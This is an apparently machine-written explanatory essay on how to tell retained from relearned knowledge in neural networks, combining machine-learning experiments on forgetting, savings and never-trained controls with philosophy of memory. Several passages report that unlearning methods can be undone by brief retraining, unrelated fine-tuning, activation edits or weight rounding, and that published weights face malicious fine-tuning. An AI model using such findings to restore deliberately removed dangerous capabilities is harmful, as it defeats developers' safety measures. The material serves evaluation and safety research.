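# Retention versus relearning of trained capabilities in neural networks

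## What it means for a network to keep, lose or relearn something

Retention means that what a neural network learned in earlier training is still stored in it, while relearning means that the network recovers a lost ability or fact through new training. The two are hard to tell apart from the network's behavior. A language model that can no longer answer a question it once answered may still store the answer in a form that doesn't show in its output, or it may have lost the answer entirely. If a little more training brings the answer back, that training may have made the stored answer accessible again or taught it to the model anew.

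A fall in the number of correct answers does not establish that new training has erased what a network knew, although such failures are commonly described that way and the description may be right in many cases. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, a doctoral thesis on networks that learn one task after another, wrote that new data will "interfere with current knowledge and erase it", an effect the field calls catastrophic forgetting.

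### Weights, training and prompting

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The lasting effects of training are stored in the weights, the numbers in this arithmetic that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. For each input, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called its internal activity, which last only while it processes that input.

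Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. A program feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and checks how much probability the network gave to the correct word. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have increased that probability, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Each such shift is called an update. The basic procedure does not protect what earlier updates achieved. Because the same weights serve many purposes, a shift that helps with the current example can undo an earlier improvement that depended on the old values.

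Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and picks up most of its facts and skills. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions politely or refuse dangerous requests. Both stages update the model's weights, so either can add knowledge or damage it.

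A prompt, the text a user gives the model, changes the model's internal activity but not its weights, so prompting is a fairly clean test of retention. If a reworded prompt brings out a fact, and the prompt neither contains the fact nor gives enough information to infer it, then the fact was already in the weights. A correct answer after fine-tuning does not show this on its own, because fine-tuning could have added the fact to the weights.

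### Three conditions behind one wrong answer

Suppose a model fails a question about something it learned in training. At least three different states of the network would produce that failure.

A model that fails to answer a question may still have the knowledge in its weights, and another prompt may retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can say Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but can't say which band played its first gig there. To find out how common this is, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage in which each fact occurs, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if most of a model's responses were right on at least one of two versions of this task. They counted it as known only if most responses were right on each of four ordinary questions,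 two in each direction.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer at once. Letting models write out intermediate reasoning first, which also leaves the weights unchanged, recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not directly recall. An ordinary accuracy score would not have distinguished any of these failures from real gaps in knowledge. However, the passage test is still a prompt, so it would count a fact as missing if the fact is in the weights but no prompt can reach it.

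A network's weights can also hold knowledge that prompts don't bring out, but a change to the weights or to the internal activity does. Nobody can try every prompt, so placing knowledge in this category depends partly on how thoroughly people have searched. But in some cases prompting fails and a direct intervention works. Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that further training on unrelated material, or an edit to the model's internal activity, often restored abilities that an unlearning method had supposedly removed.

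The word "unrelated" matters here. Training that contains nothing about a subject can hardly teach it, so whatever comes back was probably there already. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, came across an even barer case while trying to remove the ability to program in Perl, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. In some early runs they trained a model to give correct Perl solutions a lower probability, then saved its weights with fewer digits, as developers commonly do for release. In the saved copies the drop in probability was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller than in the model as trained. Rounding carries no information about Perl. (The saved copies also ran on slightly different arithmetic, and probability is not the same thing as working code, so one shouldn't lean too hard on the exact figures.)

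Alternatively, the knowledge may be gone, in the sense that the network's weights favour the lost material no more than those of a similar network that was never trained on it. The network then has to learn the material from the beginning, with whatever help its other knowledge provides. Philosophers draw a related distinction between someone who cannot recall a name and someone who would have to be told it again.

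A real failure may not fit entirely under one of these descriptions. A network can lose some facts about a subject and keep others, or keep a preference for the right answer that is too weak to make it choose that answer over a wrong one. Retraining results can also be ambiguous. Several of Proud and Fram's edited models regained at least half of their lost Perl performance after retraining on a handful of Perl examples, but these models could still program in Python and Bash. The retraining could have restored an old skill or taught a new one to a model that already had most of the necessary knowledge. The speed of recovery can help distinguish these explanations, but it has to be measured and compared with a baseline.

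### Savings and the never-trained control

The usual measure is savings, the share of the original learning effort that a learner is spared the second time:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{first-learning cost} - \text{relearning cost}}{\text{first-learning cost}}$$

The idea of measuring retention by the work saved in relearning comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. In *Memory* (1885), he described memorising lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after a delay. Relearning took about a third less work after a day and about a fifth less after a month. For a network, the work can be measured as the number of updates, provided that the updates are of the same kind both times and that training stops at the same standard, say 90% correct.

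Why should saved effort measure memory at all? Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give a short derivation. Suppose that a memory gains strength at a steady rate $\nu$, so that learning for a time $L$ builds a strength of $\nu L$, just enough to pass the test. After a delay only a fraction $f$ of that strength survives. Relearning for a time $L_t$ has to make up the difference:

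$$\nu L = f\,\nu L + \nu L_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{L - L_t}{L} = f.$$

Under these assumptions, savings equal the surviving fraction, regardless of how strong the memory was at first or how strict the test is.

The derivation assumes that learning proceeds at a steady rate. Murre and Chessa argue that this is reasonable for Ebbinghaus's own data, where a straight-line prediction explains 99.75% of the variation in relearning times. But networks often learn in bursts, and then savings of 40% need not mean that the network kept 40% of what it had learned. Savings can still show that relearning took less training than the original learning, but they can't be compared freely across experiments.

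A worse problem here is that relearning can get faster for reasons unrelated to the material. Murre and Chessa mention that people new to nonsense syllables get better at the procedure itself, so a second session goes faster even if they remember nothing of the list. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before his experiments so that this improvement would not affect his results. A network can likewise learn the question format, the vocabulary or a related subject between first learning and relearning.

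Suppose a network needs 100 updates to learn a set of facts, trains on other things until it fails questions about them, and then relearns them in 60 updates. Its raw savings are (100 − 60)/100, or 40%. To estimate how much of this is due to retention, the network can be compared with a never-trained control, a second network built the same way and given the same other training, but never the facts. If the control needs 100 updates to learn the facts, the earlier learning accounts for all 40 saved updates. If the control needs only 70, a network that had never learned the facts would have saved 30 of those 40 updates. Retention explains the other 10, which is about 14% of the control's 70. If the control needs 60, relearning speed provides no evidence of retention.

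The result depends on the choice of control, so the control has to match closely, as it does in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou taught a small language model invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In the control, the model saw Myrorak in a different statement and zoridium attached to a different name, so it was equally familiar with both words and the style of sentence but never saw the two linked. All versions then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts before Zhou taught the original facts again.

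The versions that had once learned the link recovered it about 0.69 updates sooner than the control. Facts from a separate set that the model had never seen took just under 4 updates, so the advantage is about 18% of the updates needed to learn from scratch. (The worked example uses a different denominator, and the same calculation there would give 10 out of 100, or 10%.) The effect is small in absolute terms and comes from one small model. The previously taught versions also still leaned somewhat towards the right answers before relearning began, which could have given them a head start. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for the measurable part of this lean, though the adjustment involves some extrapolation.

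Two networks with the same training history will still differ a little if the random choices made during training differ. Zhou had planned to treat two versions as equivalent if the distance between their answers fell below a set margin, but then found that versions with identical histories were farther apart than that. A gap of 10 updates between one network and one control could easily be noise, and it takes repeated runs to find out whether it is.

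### The kinds of evidence and the people who need them

Measuring savings is one of several ways to study retention. Some researchers use mathematical models of networks simple enough that they can calculate how later training changes an earlier solution and how quickly the network should recover it. Others teach a network a fact, train it on other material and keep testing it to see when the answers fail and whether any return without reteaching. Elicitation experiments test whether a capability that appears after prompting or brief fine-tuning was already present. With unlearned models, researchers vary the questions and then retrain the model to see whether the capability was really removed. Comparison with a model never trained on the material shows how much of a quick recovery is due to the earlier training. Researchers also look for traces of the material in a network's weights or activity,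 although information can be present there without affecting the answers.

Which of these matters most depends on who is asking. When a model fails a question, evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities learn only about that one prompt. If the public will only send prompts to the model, evaluators need to know whether another prompt would succeed. If the public can download the weights, evaluators also need to know what the model could do after fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of a model with published weights has to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

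For the developers who publish those weights, the important figure is the total training needed to recover a capability, whether retention or the network's other knowledge shortens it. Proud and Fram point out that anyone with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so changes to the weights can increase the computing power needed for recovery but can't make recovery impossible. In the worked example, recovery takes 60 updates. Perfect erasure would have raised this only to 70, because the network's other knowledge would still have sped up relearning. Developers can instead keep the material out of pretraining, so that there is little or nothing to retain. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, there is evidence that such filtering protects published models more robustly, although methods for reducing their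 risks remain immature overall.

People who have been promised that a company removed their data from a model need a different number, one that shows whether the model still differs from one that never had their data. In the example, that number is the gap of 10 updates. Whether the model can be taught their address again in 60 updates or 70 matters little in itself, since any model can learn an address. Wrong answers can't show this difference, and Zhou warns against treating them as evidence of deletion without recovery tests and suitable controls. A company that has only checked that its model no longer recites the address still needs both.

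## How philosophers separate retained knowledge from relearned knowledge

The distinction between knowing something and having it in mind goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is. Most of the detailed work on retention and relearning has appeared since the 1960s and deals with human memory, especially memory of events a person lived through.

### Plato and Aristotle on unused knowledge

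In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that a man who has bought a cloak possesses it even when he isn't wearing it, and that people can possess knowledge in the same way. He then compares the mind to an aviary that is empty in childhood. Learning something means catching a bird and shutting it in. To use what he has learned, the owner must catch the bird again. He may catch the wrong one, as when someone who knows his numbers gives eleven instead of twelve as the sum of seven and five.

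Socrates remarks that the hunt inside the aviary looks strangely like learning, since a man who knows his numbers and sets out to count seems to be learning from himself what he already knows. The picture explains why this isn't ordinary learning: the bird was already in the cage. But someone who sees only the bird in the owner's hand can't tell whether it came from the cage or from the field. (Plato was trying to explain how people make mistakes, and Socrates ends up dissatisfied with the aviary as an explanation of that. His complaint doesn't affect the difference between possessing a bird and holding it.)

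In the *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy to try to show that the boy has had a piece of knowledge all along. He asks how long the sides of a square must be for it to have twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy suggests four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, then three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws diagonals, and the boy counts the pieces and agrees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Meno, who owns the boy, confirms that nobody has taught him geometry. Socrates concludes that the boy has recovered knowledge his soul acquired before birth.

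The argument works only if Socrates' questions gave the boy no information, which is hard to accept. Socrates draws the line that solves the problem, and many of the boy's answers are little more than "yes". Even with neutral questions, the boy might have worked out the answer from the drawing on the spot, so a correct answer without prior lessons doesn't establish that the answer was already stored.

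In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), book 2, chapter 5, Aristotle distinguished three senses in which a person can be called a knower of grammar. The person may simply be human, and so able to learn it. He may have learned it and be able to use it whenever he likes, provided nothing external prevents him. Or he may be using it now to recognise a particular letter A. The untaught person and the trained but idle one both know grammar only potentially, but the untaught person has to change through instruction, while the trained one only has to start using what he has learned. Aristotle doubted that starting to use knowledge counted as alteration at all.

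This leaves out a person who learned something but fails when he tries to use it, although nothing outside him gets in the way. Aristotle considered this case in a shorter work, *On Memory and Recollection*. He pointed out that someone can learn the same thing twice, so recollecting must differ from learning again. His test was whether the person can get from some starting point to the next thing by his own effort. If he can go on only with someone else's help, he no longer remembers. The test works well for a half-forgotten poem, but it is too strict as a definition, because people often do remember a name once somebody else has said it. Part of the modern debate is about how much help is compatible with remembering.

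### Knowing now because one knew before

Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to ask where knowledge is kept when it isn't being used, as Plato's image of the aviary invites us to do. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that when we say someone remembers the Greek alphabet, we usually mean that he learned it and hasn't forgotten it. We mean that he can do things like recite the alphabet or notice a missing letter, not that some hidden event is happening in his mind.

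Norman Malcolm used a similar idea to define remembering in *Knowledge and Certainty* (1963). On his definition, a person remembers that something is so if he knows it now because he knew it before. Malcolm took "because" to mean that the person would not know it now if he had not known it before. Malcolm held at the time that ordinary talk of memory implies nothing about causes or mechanisms, according to De Brigard's *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (2020).

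The definition is appealing partly because it fits how people speak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* points out that it sounds incoherent to say that Sally remembers she has visited Rhode Island but doesn't know that she has. It also describes a harder case, of a kind that Robert Audi and Sven Bernecker have used. You remember that Plato taught Aristotle, until your friends prank you with convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. You keep the belief, but your reasons for it are no longer good enough for knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether you still remember. But nothing in the story suggests that the fact has left your mind, so a fact can stay stored after you stop knowing it.

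A more damaging case appears in "Remembering" (1966), an influential paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Lai (2024) quotes the passage in *Relearning and remembering*. Someone knows a fact, writes it in his diary, forgets it completely and later learns it again from the diary. If he had no other source, he would not know the fact now unless he had known it before, as Malcolm's conditional requires. Yet he may remember it only from the day he read the diary. His present knowledge depends on his earlier knowledge through what he wrote in the diary, and for a time in between he didn't know the fact.

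### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

Martin and Deutscher tried to specify the right kind of dependence. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out their three basic conditions for remembering something:

1. The person now represents the thing, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed the thing or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it.
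3. The past experience was operative in producing a state, or a series of states, in the person, which was finally operative in producing the present representation.

Representing here includes much more than describing or picturing. Painting a scene can count, and so can swimming in the right circumstances. The person need not believe that he is remembering. In an example De Brigard retells, a painter sets out to paint an imaginary landscape, and his parents recognise the view from a house where the family lived many years before. He doesn't recall living there. Martin and Deutscher held that he is still remembering, because the only reasonable explanation of the match is that he once saw the view.

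They chose the word "operative" to avoid a conditional like Malcolm's. A cause can be operative even if something else would have produced the same result at the same moment. Suppose a woman recalls a telephone number while a friend stands by, ready to say it if she hesitates. If she had forgotten the number, she would still have said it with the friend's help, but she didn't need that help, and she did remember.

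The causal condition still rules out lucky matches. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, give the example of Roger, who attends a magic show, loses all memory in an accident and afterwards makes up stories about his past. One of the stories happens to match the magic show in every detail, but the show played no part in producing it.

Martin and Deutscher's best-known case is harder to exclude. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. In a second accident, a blow to the head destroys Kent's memory of a period that includes the first. Gray then tells Kent the details Kent had given him. Kent eventually forgets this conversation but retains the details, and he believes he remembers the accident. Álvarez's *Remembering and relearning* quotes Martin and Deutscher as writing that it is "clear" that he does not. Yet he meets all three conditions: his account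 is accurate, he was there, and his experience helped cause his account. It led him to tell Gray, who later told him the details and so put him in the state that now produces the account.

Martin and Deutscher considered solving this problem by requiring the causal chain to stay inside the person's body, but found the requirement both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of cases like a student who can't remember what he read in a chemistry book, so he inscribes the formulae on his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. To show that the requirement is too strong, they imagined creatures that receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing while apart from it. When connected to the box, the creatures remember as people do, without asking it questions,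 so a chain that runs outside the body can still support remembering. Sutton and Windhorst connect the example to later arguments that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if the person uses it automatically enough.

Kent's trouble, on Martin and Deutscher's view, is that nothing now at work in him goes back to the accident without a break. They added that the past experience must be operative in producing the very state that produces the representation when someone prompts him. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, explains how this excludes Kent. If somebody asks about the accident today, the state behind his answer came into being when Gray spoke to him, and the state that the accident itself produced has gone. (Langland-Hassan notes that all the states in a series must be of the same kind. Otherwise one could string together a state of Kent's brain, a state of Gray's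 and another of Kent's, and the case would get back in.)

The condition mentions prompting because outside help doesn't always turn remembering into relearning. In strict prompting, the extreme case, the prompt supplies everything that the person then gives back. The student with the marked palm is in this position, since he can produce only what he wrote there. But a person who hears a full account of a past event may also find that it comes back to him. As Michaelian and Robins read them, Martin and Deutscher allowed remembering even with extensive prompting, provided that a state left by the original experience also contributes. An observer may be unable to tell whether it does, because the person's words can be the same either way. Further evidence, such as the person correcting a detail that the prompter got wrong, would be needed to show that he was drawing on more than the prompt.

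Another case led Martin and Deutscher to say what the surviving state must be like. In Michaelian and Robins's version, Roger is hypnotized at the magic show, which lets people later put him into a highly suggestible state. His friend Lane does this and describes the show to him, and Roger accepts the description. The suggestibility Roger acquired at the show helps produce his account, but it would have led him to accept a false description just as readily.

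To exclude this, Martin and Deutscher required the lasting state to be a memory trace, described as a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, somewhat as the groove of a record corresponds to the music. Most later philosophers find this too specific about how a brain stores things and require only that the trace represent the past event. The trace must still carry the content that the person later recalls, so a mere susceptibility acquired on the same occasion is not enough.

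### Whether retention needs a trace

Roger Squires argued in "Memory Unchained" (1969) that retention needs no causal link between the original experience and the later recollection. Furlong's "Memory Re-Chained" (1972) summarises the argument with Squires's analogy of a sack of grain. A sack that sits in a granary from January to August is there in August because it has been there all along, not because the January sack produced the August one. Likewise, if someone can still recall a visit to the University of Tbilisi five years ago, the explanation is that he has retained an ability, and no causal chain back to the visit is needed.

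Squires doesn't need to mention traces to distinguish Kent from someone who remembers. The blow to the head ended Kent's ability to describe the accident, and Gray gave him a new ability to describe it. Abilities that people have but can't use are harder for Squires to explain. A man fails to recall a name on Monday and recalls it unaided on Tuesday. If the ability is being able to produce the name on demand, he lost it and regained it without anyone teaching him, which is mysterious. If he had it all along, then on Monday he differed from a man who had never heard the name, and that difference starts to look a lot like a trace. Squires could accept the difference and still deny that it has to be a separate item or resemble the past event, which seems reasonable.

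In *Memory and Mind* (1977), Malcolm argued instead that even if a past experience causes a memory, nothing has to connect the two in the time between. Bertrand Russell had suggested something similar in 1921. De Brigard describes Malcolm's example of a person who reports that a boat capsized last week. If asked how he knows, he can answer that he saw it happen. By ordinary standards, his explanation is complete without reference to any process that continued through the week.

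Malcolm thought that philosophers infer memory traces because they dislike the idea of a cause acting across a gap in time, and some did argue roughly that way. Rosen (1975), in *An Argument for the Logical Notion of a Memory Trace*, set out to deduce that traces exist from a few empirical assumptions. The one Rosen considered most interesting was that causes and effects are contiguous in space and time.

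De Brigard argues that even if causes can act across a gap in time, many facts about memory are better explained with traces than without them. In Kent's case, for example, if the first accident acted directly on his later recall, with nothing in him to connect the two, it is unclear why a blow to the head in between should have made any difference. One could add a rule that the past acts directly unless the head suffers a blow, and further rules for strokes, drugs and old age, but this would amount to tracking a state of the brain without mentioning it.

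This is a good reason to believe that remembering depends on something lasting, but a weaker reason to believe in traces as Martin and Deutscher pictured them, each produced by a single event and recording only that event. Heil (1978), in *Traces of Things Past*, maintained that trace theories are philosophical theories, not hypotheses about how memory works. The more recent objections come largely from the science of memory.

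### The argument that relearning can be remembering

Exclusionism is Álvarez's name for the view that no case of relearning is a case of remembering. Many philosophers of memory have held this view, and he finds that they support it mainly by saying that Kent obviously, or intuitively, does not remember. Álvarez argues that a case of relearning can also be a case of remembering if any one of three current theories that draw on scientific research is right.

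Simulation theory, whose main advocate is Kourken Michaelian, treats remembering as a kind of imagining aimed at one's own past. Its supporters cite evidence that people use the same brain system to recall the past and imagine the future, and that recall combines information from various sources. On this theory, a person remembers an event if their representation of it comes from a properly working system that tends to produce accurate results, even if no information from the event itself survives.

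Álvarez describes a man who reports an event from when he was three. He forgot it in the ordinary way, his parents later told him about it, and he has since forgotten that they told him. If his memory is working properly, simulation theory gives no reason to deny that he remembers the event. Michaelian once tried to exclude such cases by requiring the person to contribute some content of his own. He later abandoned this requirement and, according to Langland-Hassan, came to think that remembering and relearning should not be distinguished.

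The idea that memories share storage raises a different challenge. On the distributed view, inspired by neural-network models, a trace is a pattern of connections that many experiences have shaped and that helps produce memories of many events. For example, a pattern linking colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner might help someone remember both a conference and a summer school. Langland-Hassan compares such traces to stage sets that a theatre company reuses in different scenes, while Martin and Deutscher's traces are more like recordings of single occasions.

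If the conversation with Gray can shape the same trace that the accident shaped, it is unclear how a later memory could come from one and not the other. A defender of exclusionism could require only that the trace come partly from the original event. Álvarez answers that when experiences truly share a trace, the influence of any single one cannot be distinguished.

That answer seems too quick, because an experience can change a shared pattern without being stored separately within it. A cook can't pick the salt back out of a soup, but the soup would still taste different without it. We may be unable to establish whether an experience made such a difference to a person, because nobody can rerun a life with one event left out. For a neural network, a never-trained control comes close to doing that. If the blow to the head removed everything the accident had contributed, Kent does not meet even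 the weaker requirement that the experience make a difference.

In Markus Werning's minimal-trace theory, each event leaves a separate trace, but the trace has no content. It is a bare sequence of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and general knowledge stored elsewhere fills in the scene during recall. Kent's trace of the accident is gone, so he would not count as remembering it if Werning did not also count second-hand experience. Someone who follows a vivid story simulates its sights and movements in order to understand it, and the simulation can leave a trace. So Kent may experience the accident second-hand while Gray describes it, form a new trace, and later use that trace to remember the accident. Álvarez grants that a minimal-trace theory without second-hand experience would be coherent, and such a theory would also avoid his argument.

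Causal theorists have replied in several ways. Sarah Robins argues that having separate traces for separate events is consistent with current memory science. In a passage that Lai quotes, she says that in remembering, the same system keeps the capacity to produce the representation throughout, while in relearning, the system loses that capacity and has to acquire the information again. Bernecker accepts that the brain may spread a trace over many connections, but holds that content still passes from the experience to the memory along an unbroken chain.

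Langland-Hassan accepts that many events can share a trace and looks elsewhere for what links a memory to the right event. He thinks remembering combines traces with other information and cues, so a representation can depend on a particular experience in more than one way. Álvarez considers a version of this view in which the link is a belief or feeling about the event, formed at the time and kept ever since. Kent presumably lost that belief or feeling along with everything else. Álvarez objects that the belief and the trace are separate, so someone could lose the trace and keep the belief. He also sees no reason for the extra requirement except to exclude Kent.

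There may be a better reason to draw the distinction. Robins, whom Álvarez also quotes, likens it to the one between eyewitness testimony and hearsay. Suppose Gray misheard Kent the first time and thought the other car was red. Kent will now say it was red, but his agreement with Gray won't confirm the color, because he got it from Gray. If Kent had kept something from the accident, his word could have been a partly independent check. This is a practical reason to keep track of where information came from, whatever we call Kent's state. If Álvarez's argument succeeds, it changes which cases count as remembering, but in Martin and Deutscher's story, everything Kent now has about the accident still came back to him from outside.

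Lai proposes that remembering and relearning differ in degree. Mixed cases make this view attractive. If Kent had kept a few details after the blow and Gray had supplied the others, Kent's later account would be partly retained and partly relearned. Saying only whether he remembers would leave out how much of his memory survived, which is more useful to know.

### Whether forgetting is loss

The cases of Kent and the diarist work only if both forget completely, but philosophers have written little about what forgetting is. Frise (2018), in *Forgetting*, points out that "forget" appears only three times in Martin and Deutscher's paper. A common view equates forgetting with loss. Davis, Loftus and colleagues, in *Forgetting*, define it as the loss of learned information over time. In the most developed such theory that Frise considers, a record is lost if it has been eliminated from memory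 or if it is still there but suitable cues can't reach it.

Frise argues that even this is too narrow, because people can forget things that are neither eliminated from memory nor inaccessible. Suppose someone studies a list of obscure words from astrophysics and later fails to recall them, even with good hints such as first letters and rhymes, although on another occasion he could succeed. Frise maintains that he is forgetting the words at that moment, but one failed attempt doesn't show that they are inaccessible. Similarly, a man who means to phone a friend at noon may forget because he is preoccupied, yet he still has the intention, and an alarm might have reminded him.

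On Frise's own theory, a person forgets something at a given time if he has learned it by then, fails to access it internally, and either intends to access it or finds it inaccessible. Outside sources don't count as internal access, so if you have to watch footage to find out what you did a year ago, you have still forgotten it. Since access can be partial, so can forgetting. A person can also forget something he still knows. A quiz contestant who can't recall the fifth president of the United States may know that it was James Monroe, and may even be able to rule out James Madison while he tries to remember.

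The theory fits the ordinary meaning of "forget" well, but it counts elimination, blocked access and a momentary lapse all as forgetting. Someone who has forgotten something therefore may or may not need to relearn it. Martin and Deutscher could avoid the issue because they made up the case and stated that the blow "destroys" Kent's memory. A doctor treating a real Kent would know only that Kent had so far failed to describe the accident. If Kent described it after talking to Gray, the doctor couldn't rule out that Gray had reminded him.

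### Having an ability without showing it

Ryle and Squires thought that remembering is keeping an ability. Applying their view requires knowing what it takes to have an ability that isn't being used. An old answer, the conditional analysis, is that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They first consider whether a person named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single correct verdict could be luck, and a wrong one could be due to poor lighting. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead if Kevin has memorised those particular vases or is only separating battered vases from well-preserved ones.

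On their definition, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at the task across questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. A failure under one prompt therefore doesn't count against the capability if the model would succeed reliably under another.

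Harding and Sharadin replace trying with being directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has a will or intentions. Under the purely behavioural test they propose, an output is directed at a task if it changes when something relevant to the task changes and otherwise stays the same. For example, if a model's answer of 57 to "23 plus 34" is directed at addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rephrasing the question should not. A model first instructed to answer 57 to everything also gets the sum right, but its answer doesn't depend on the numbers, so it isn't directed at addition.

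An output can pass this test and still be wrong, so a model can try and fail. Evaluators discard the outputs that aren't attempts and measure how reliably the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test is rough, because almost any change to the input matters for a task such as translation, and one can't always tell from behaviour alone what an output was directed at. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a model that attempts only a very narrow range of questions.

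The analysis gives a natural description of suppression. Developers often fine-tune a model on human judgments of its answers, partly to prevent outputs like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest that, for most capabilities, the fine-tuned model tries less often but would still succeed if it tried, so the conditional remains true.

The main difficulty arises if such fine-tuning works perfectly. Suppose that no prompt whatever can get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it has the capability according to the analysis. Harding and Sharadin think that we would rather say that the fine-tuning had removed it. (They aren't sure that the conditional is clearly true or false here, given how little they mean by "trying".)

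Conditional analyses of human abilities have the same problem. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man has such a morbid aversion to red sweets that he can't choose to take one. He would take one if he chose to, yet it seems wrong to say that he can.

Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment from the literature on human abilities. Under it, a model has a capability only if some action is practically available to it and trying that action would typically result in the model doing the thing in question. They suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs that would count as performing it. This handles the case of perfect fine-tuning, but it also means that the capability fades as fine-tuning makes the relevant actions less probable, even if the weights still hold everything needed for success. A model whose knowledge was perfectly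 suppressed and one whose knowledge was erased would both lack the capability. That may be an acceptable use of the word, but it can't be used to determine whether the knowledge is still there.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so on their account further fine-tuning produces a new model, and its success does not directly show that the old model had the capability. They accept that if very little fine-tuning is enough, compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had it. As with Gray's conversation with Kent, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the new training could have supplied by itself.

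## Mathematical models of forgetting and recovery

Small networks that learn a list of unrelated facts, forget them and then retrain on half of the list can also improve on the other half. Because the facts are unrelated, the retraining can't have taught the network those answers. In the simplest networks, researchers can calculate when the other half will improve and by how much. Researchers now test language models the same way, by retraining them on part of what an unlearning method was meant to remove.

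### Why shared weights allow recovery

Because facts share weights, practice on a few damaged facts can push those weights back towards their old values and so help the other damaged facts too. If each fact had its own weights, relearning one would do nothing for the rest.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 arbitrary pairings of ten-digit binary strings. After 1,300 passes through the list, it reproduced all of them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairings alone, which damaged its recall of the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in the retraining, its recall of the other 50 improved almost as much as its recall of the 50 in the training set. The result held even when they retrained it on only 10.

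They compared the effect to refocusing a camera. If someone knocks a camera out of focus, a new photograph of a familiar scene, set beside an old sharp one, is enough to work out the blur. The same correction then sharpens every other picture the camera takes. (The "fast weights" of the title were a second set of weights that faded by 1% after each update, so that the network could restore old pairings temporarily without losing the new ones for good. Hinton and Plaut's analysis of the recovery applies just as well without them.)

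How much one pairing helps another depends on how much their inputs overlap. Hinton and Plaut calculated this for a simpler network with random inputs of zeros and ones. At the start of retraining, a small step on one pairing improves another by a quarter, on average, of what a step on that other pairing would achieve. The quarters add up. With 50 of 100 pairings in retraining, an unpractised pairing receives 50 quarters, while a practised one receives its own full step and 49 quarters, so the ratio between their improvements is

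$$\frac{50\times 0.25}{1+49\times 0.25}\approx 0.94.$$

If the inputs contain equal numbers of ones and minus ones, most pairs of long inputs barely overlap, and retraining on one pairing helps another less as the inputs get longer. In either case, the effect weakens as retraining goes on.

Training on new material alone can also improve performance on forgotten material. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, taught a similar network 100 pairings, damaged them by training on five new ones, and then trained the network on another five new ones. In 241 of 380 runs (63%), performance on the original 100 improved after one pass through the final five. After the fifth pass, fewer than half of the runs still showed an improvement. When Harvey and Stone instead damaged the old pairings by shifting the weights at random, 65% of runs improved after one pass, and a majority remained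 improved for all 50 passes.

Their explanation is geometric. The weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Forgetting moves the point from the original solution to somewhere on a sphere around it. Training on something else then moves the point towards a new target. If the path first passes through the inside of the sphere, the weights get closer to the original solution for a while. When the new target's distance from the original solution is 1.41 times the sphere's radius, this happens for 75% of starting points in two dimensions, 85% in three, and nearly all in hundreds.

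The experiments showed a much weaker effect than that, presumably because training doesn't move weights in straight lines and the damage from new learning isn't in random directions. The 380 runs shared one original task and drew on only 20 sets of new pairings, so they were far from independent.

Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that the effect might be related to what statisticians call shrinkage, which doesn't depend on memory. If a damaged network's outputs are too widely scattered, training that pulls them towards moderate values will lower the average squared error, even on questions the network holds no information about. So an improvement after unrelated training doesn't by itself prove retention, particularly if it is measured by average error rather than the number of correct answers.

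Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalization, which doesn't. They found that networks with hidden units (units between the input and the output) recovered unpractised items even without generalization. The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their original values.

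### The free-lunch theorem

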